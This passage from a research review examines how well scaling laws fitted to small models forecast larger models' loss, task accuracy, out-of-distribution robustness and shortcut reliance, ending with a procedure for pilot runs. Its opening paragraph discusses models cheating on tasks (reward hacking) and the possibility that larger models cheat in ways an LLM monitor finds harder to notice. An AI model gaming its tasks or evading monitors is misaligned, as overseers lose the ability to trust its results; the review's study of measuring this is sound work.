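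Measured rates of cheating also depend on how much of it is detected. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used a language model to look for cheating in other models' reasoning and actions. It treats its counts as lower bounds because the language model may miss cases. If larger models cheat in ways that are harder to notice, their measured rate could fall while their true rate stays the same or rises.

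## Tests of how well small-model trends predict larger models

Deng and colleagues could measure the error of their reward-hacking forecast because they also trained the larger model. Researchers who study shortcuts seldom do this. Most such tests come from research on scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, training data or computing power. Even in that field, systematic comparisons of forecasting methods are recent. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) reports the first systematic comparison to cover different kinds of data, using 12,548 saved copies of language and vision-language models.

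Average loss on data from the same source as the training data is the easiest quantity to predict. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to particle-physics models trained with up to 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, then predicted the loss of five models trained with up to 113 times as much compute. The largest error was 0.66%. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted formulas to language models with up to 4 billion parameters and tested them on 23 larger models. The average error was 1.34% for a simple power law and 0.79% for a formula that allows some curvature.

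Percentage errors in loss make forecasts look more accurate than they are, because part of the loss is a floor that no model can get below. If a model's loss is 2.0 and the floor is 1.7, a 1% error is 0.02, which is nearly 7% of the 0.3 that training can remove.

### Predicting loss on one dataset from loss on another

A forecast of OOD performance needs a link between two distributions. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 language models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters on six datasets, some of them ordinary web text and one entirely code. For a model with loss L₀ on its own training distribution, they found that the loss L₁ on another dataset followed

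L₁ ≈ K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁.

E₀ is the loss that would remain on the training distribution even if the model and its training set were unlimited, and E₁ is the same floor for the other dataset. The researchers estimate both floors from separate scaling laws, then fit K and κ.

The exponent κ determines whether equal reductions in training loss bring growing or shrinking reductions in test loss. Suppose that K is 1 and that L₀ − E₀ falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25, so the second step is half as long as the first. With κ = 0.5, the test loss falls by 0.29 and then by 0.21, which is more than half as much. With κ = 2, it falls by 0.75 and then by 0.19, which is about a quarter as much. Brandfonbrener and colleagues saw shrinking gains when they used code to test models trained on web text, and growing gains on many multiple-choice tasks. They suggest that those tasks resemble rare parts of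 the training data, which models fit only when they are larger or train for longer.

They then trained six models with 3.3 billion parameters and about 20 times the compute of the largest run used to fit the curves, and report that the curves extrapolated well. The models' losses on other datasets were also approaching limits well above what training directly on those datasets would achieve, so more training on the same data would not close that gap.

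In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 6,000 saved copies of language models to find what determines the curve, changing one design or training choice at a time. The training data had by far the largest effect. Model size, context length and optimiser settings made almost no difference. Changing the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces, usually had a minor effect, and so did replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different architecture. One group of public models deviated from the expected curve, possibly because they share weights between their first and last layers.

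The table shows four of their models, each trained on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, and C4 is general web text.

| Model | Training data | Average loss on five validation texts | Average loss on five tasks | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 417 million | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| Llama, 417 million | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
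| Mamba, 421 million | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| Mamba, 421 million | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |

The two Llama models have the same validation loss, but their task losses differ by 0.74. Most of that gap comes from MMLU, and the C4 model did slightly better on two of the other tasks. A developer who changed the training data between the pilots and the large run could therefore get a badly wrong forecast of task loss even after predicting validation loss perfectly. *SuperValid* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem within single runs. Switching the training data partway through made the relation between ordinary validation loss and benchmark scores shift abruptly. Loss on text written specially about the benchmarks' subject matter tracked the scores more steadily.

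Model size hardly changes the curve, which is encouraging for forecasters, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues had no matched pairs of ID and OOD test sets, and none of their tasks was built to reverse a shortcut. When K and κ are positive, L₁ also falls whenever L₀ falls, so the formula cannot describe some of the most important failures, in which a model improves on its training distribution but gets worse where the shortcut misleads.

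### Smooth losses and irregular accuracies

Loss-to-loss studies of multiple-choice tasks usually score only the probability of the right answer. Suppose this probability rises from 0.2 in a small model to 0.3 in a larger one, while the probability of a wrong answer suggested by a shortcut rises from 0.15 to 0.4. The loss improves from 1.61 to 1.20, but the larger model now chooses the wrong answer. Loss can therefore follow a smooth law while accuracy changes erratically.

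Erratic trends turn out to be common. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 language tasks from an earlier project that had reported predictable scaling. They looked for tasks where performance y followed a curve such as

y = a × exp(c × x) + b,

where x measures how badly the model predicts a validation text. On this view performance is a linear function of a transformed loss. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, fitted closely. On the other 28, performance fell with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or was too noisy to judge. The figure of 39% describes how well a curve fits existing models. The share of tasks with accurate forecasts for larger models could be lower, since a curve can fit well and still extrapolate badly.

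Small changes in setup altered the trends. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, models trained on the RedPajama corpus seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when the validation text came from C4. The order reversed when the validation text was computer code. The researchers also compared trends on ten tasks that two projects had both used, and three differed clearly. Performance on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one project and followed a clean curve in the other, which used more answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend in one project because that project's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

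### Formulas that allow for bends

Most scaling laws can only rise or only fall. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly. With one break it is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f).

Here y is a measure such as error, and x is the quantity that grows, such as parameters or training examples. On a plot with logarithmic axes, c₀ sets the slope of the first segment, and c₁ sets how much the slope changes at the break. The break lies at x = d, and a smaller f makes it sharper. The constant a is the limit that y approaches if it keeps falling, and b sets the height of the curve.

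Caballero and colleagues compared this formula with four simpler ones by fitting each to results at smaller scales and predicting results at larger ones. It extrapolated best on 69% of image-classification tasks, where the amount of training data grew, and on 75% of language tasks. The next best formula did best on 14% of the image tasks.

The formula can describe a bend, but fitting it to small models may not predict one. Suppose c₀ = 0.3 and c₁ = −0.5, so that error falls before the break and rises after it. If the break is fairly sharp (f = 0.2), the last factor in the formula differs from 1 by about one part in a million for a model ten times smaller than the break, which no experiment could detect. If the break is very gradual (f = 1), the difference is about 5%, which careful measurements might reveal. Even then, four pilot sizes cannot determine the formula's six unknown constants,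 and each further break adds three more.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network. The network uses a language model's accuracy on a task during the first 20% of its training run, along with the probabilities the model gives to individual words of a validation text, to predict accuracy for the rest of the run. Across 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve, even though the curve used the true future loss. Broken scaling laws also used the true future loss, but did worse than the S-shaped curve on six of the ten tasks and task groups reported in detail.

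The network also gives a range for each prediction, and its 80% ranges contained 77.6% of the results. It was trained on runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters and still did well on public models with up to 12 billion. But a developer can use it only after completing a fifth of the large run. It was tested on ordinary benchmarks, and the work of LaBonte and Muthukumar suggests that early training can be a poor guide to shortcuts.

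Some small pilot models are too weak to show any trend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives models hints of varying strength, fits a single scaling law relating score to compute and hint level on the smallest models in a family, and uses it to predict how larger models will score without hints. A shortcut test could similarly vary how strongly the cue points to the wrong answer, so that small models also give informative scores.

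### Very small models and the cost of poor tuning

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that poor tuning is the main reason forecasts fail, although researchers have often blamed pilot experiments that were too small. They fitted scaling laws to language models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws' predictions at 268 million. For each size, they tried many random configurations of settings such as learning rate and batch size, and used the best result.

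With 4 configurations per size, no law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to estimate one. With 64 the law was clear but extrapolated weakly, and with 256 it was accurate. The full search, which used more than 800 configurations at each of the four small sizes, gave a typical error of about 0.004 bits per character at 268 million parameters.

Small models need careful tuning because good settings are rarer for them. The share of configurations within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. If a developer tries the same few settings at every size, the small models will be further from their best than the large ones, and the slope of the trend will partly reflect tuning. The same bias could affect a trend in shortcut reliance, although Lourie and colleagues measured only pretraining loss and a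 few ordinary tasks.

Even with good tuning, forecasts for much larger models were unreliable. The researchers repeated the fit with independent samples of 128 runs at each of the four small sizes. The resulting curves agreed near those sizes but diverged at larger ones. For very large models, a scaling law's prediction is little more than its estimate of the loss floor, and small models give almost no information about that floor.

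Their comparison of two transformer designs shows how assumptions about the floor can change a prediction. The designs differ in where they place the layers that rescale the network's internal signals. When the researchers allowed each design its own floor, extrapolation suggested that the older one would eventually do better. When they assumed a common floor, the newer one stayed ahead. They favour the newer design because it scaled better near the range they measured and was easier to tune. They limit their advice to experiments that keep the training data fixed, so it doesn't cover whether to change that data, the decision a developer most needs to make about a shortcut.

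### A scaling law for OOD robustness

Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, fitted OOD performance directly to model size. Dense retrieval systems turn queries and documents into lists of numbers and return the documents closest to the query. The researchers trained such systems on web searches, using language models with 0.5 to 87 million parameters, and tested them on other material such as medical questions and news. OOD loss followed

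loss = (M / size)^μ + δ,

where M, μ and δ are fitted constants. The fit was close, with an R² of 0.989 on the Chinese data. OOD loss fell more slowly with size than ID loss did, while additional training data helped OOD loss more.

Liu and colleagues estimate that improving both in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) performance by 10% over a leading 7-billion-parameter system would take about 175 billion parameters and ten times the training data. A model that size would be roughly 2,000 times larger than their largest, and they did not test the trend on a larger model. Their OOD score is an average over many datasets, so it could improve while performance on one of them got worse.

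The law did not hold in a harsher test, in which the researchers replaced important words in irrelevant documents with synonyms chosen to raise each document's ranking. Results for ordinary models fluctuated too much to fit a curve. After the models were trained on similar attacks, their results followed a curve again, with an R² of 0.908 for model size.

This attack is probably the closest any of these studies comes to testing a misleading cue, and the smooth trend failed to predict it. None of the studies reverses a known shortcut and then predicts how a larger model will respond. The particle-physics study, *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* and the small-scale experiments forecast loss on familiar data. The loss-to-loss studies forecast loss on other datasets, and the remaining language studies mainly forecast task performance. Broken scaling laws have also fitted results on fairness, adversarial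 attacks and OOD tests in robotics, which are closer to shortcut reliance but do not isolate a shortcut. Accurate forecasts of loss are evidence that training is regular, but they provide little evidence about whether shortcut reliance is equally regular.

### How wide the interval should be

*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that most methods for fitting scaling laws give a single best estimate. A small calculation shows how much uncertainty a single estimate can hide. Suppose a developer trains four models, with 10⁷, 10^7.5, 10⁸ and 10^8.5 parameters, and measures each one's accuracy on a test where the shortcut is reversed. The developer then fits a straight line to probit-scaled accuracy against u, the base-10 logarithm of the parameter count. Individual results scatter around the true line with a standard deviation s of 0.1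 on the probit scale, or about 4 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%. The fitted line predicts 50% accuracy for a model with 10^10.5 parameters, 100 times as many as the largest pilot model.

For K pilots, the standard deviation of the forecast error is

s × √(1 + 1/K + (u* − ū)² / S),

where u* is the target's value of u, ū is the pilots' average and S is the sum of their squared distances from that average. Here u* is 10.5, ū is 7.75 and S is 1.25, which gives 0.1 × √7.3 = 0.27. If the developer already knows s, the 95% interval is 1.96 times this on either side, or ±0.53 on the probit scale. That corresponds to accuracies from about 30% to 70%.

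In practice, the developer would have to estimate s from the same four points. Fitting the line leaves only two degrees of freedom, so the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 4.30 and the interval widens to 12–88%. The table repeats the calculation for nearer targets, again assuming a forecast of 50%.

| Size of the target model | 95% interval, s known | 95% interval, s estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ parameters | 38% to 62% | 25% to 75% |
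| 10^9.5 parameters | 35% to 65% | 20% to 80% |
| 10^10.5 parameters | 30% to 70% | 12% to 88% |

These intervals assume that the straight line is correct. If the true curve bends beyond the pilots, the error could be larger still.

An appendix by Lourie and colleagues gives the weight of each pilot in such a forecast as

1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū) / S,

where u_j is that pilot's value of u. From the smallest pilot to the largest, the weights here are −1.4, −0.3, 0.8 and 1.9. If the largest model happens to score 0.1 too high, the forecast rises by 0.19, from 50% to about 58%. Repeated runs help a great deal. With five independent runs at each size, and s estimated from all 20, the interval for the most distant target narrows to between 38% and 62%.

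### A procedure for pilot runs

The following steps would give a developer a forecast of shortcut reliance that the pilots themselves can partly check.

1. Fix the data. Every pilot should train on the mixture planned for the large model, with the same share of examples where the shortcut fails, the same label errors and the same weighting of groups. A proposed change to the data needs its own set of pilots.

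2. Tune each size separately. The developer should choose settings by ID loss if that is how the large model's settings will be chosen, because choosing pilots by their score on the shortcut test would make them look safer than the large model. If training data grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. Trying 256 configurations at each of the four sizes above would then cost about 3% of one run at 10^10.5 parameters.

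3. Run several seeds with the chosen settings. Lourie and colleagues kept the seeds fixed while they varied other settings, so their results do not show how much seeds matter. Five runs per size are enough to estimate ordinary scatter, though far too few to find a shortcut that only a small share of runs adopts.

4. Test with the shortcut reversed and the core feature unchanged, and record accuracy separately where the shortcut helps and where it misleads. A thousand examples are usually enough, but more than one test set is advisable. Hog, Mallik and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models*, found that choosing the best models on too few datasets made their performance look better than it was on new ones. In more than 6,000 training runs, this bias became negligible with 8 datasets for one measure and 20 for another.

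5. Hold out the largest pilot size, predict its results from the others, and only then fit the final trend to all the sizes. With a single run per size, this check is almost worthless. The three remaining points would give a 95% interval from about 1% to 99%, so nearly any result would pass. With five runs per size, the interval for the held-out average is about 43% to 57%, and a bend in the trend has a reasonable chance of showing up. Passing the check supports a forecast about as far ahead as the held-out size, which here is a factor of three.

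6. Report an interval with the forecast, and state which formula it assumes. If a second plausible formula fits the pilots equally well, the developer should report its forecast too. When the runs at one size split into clusters, each cluster's share and accuracy need their own forecasts.
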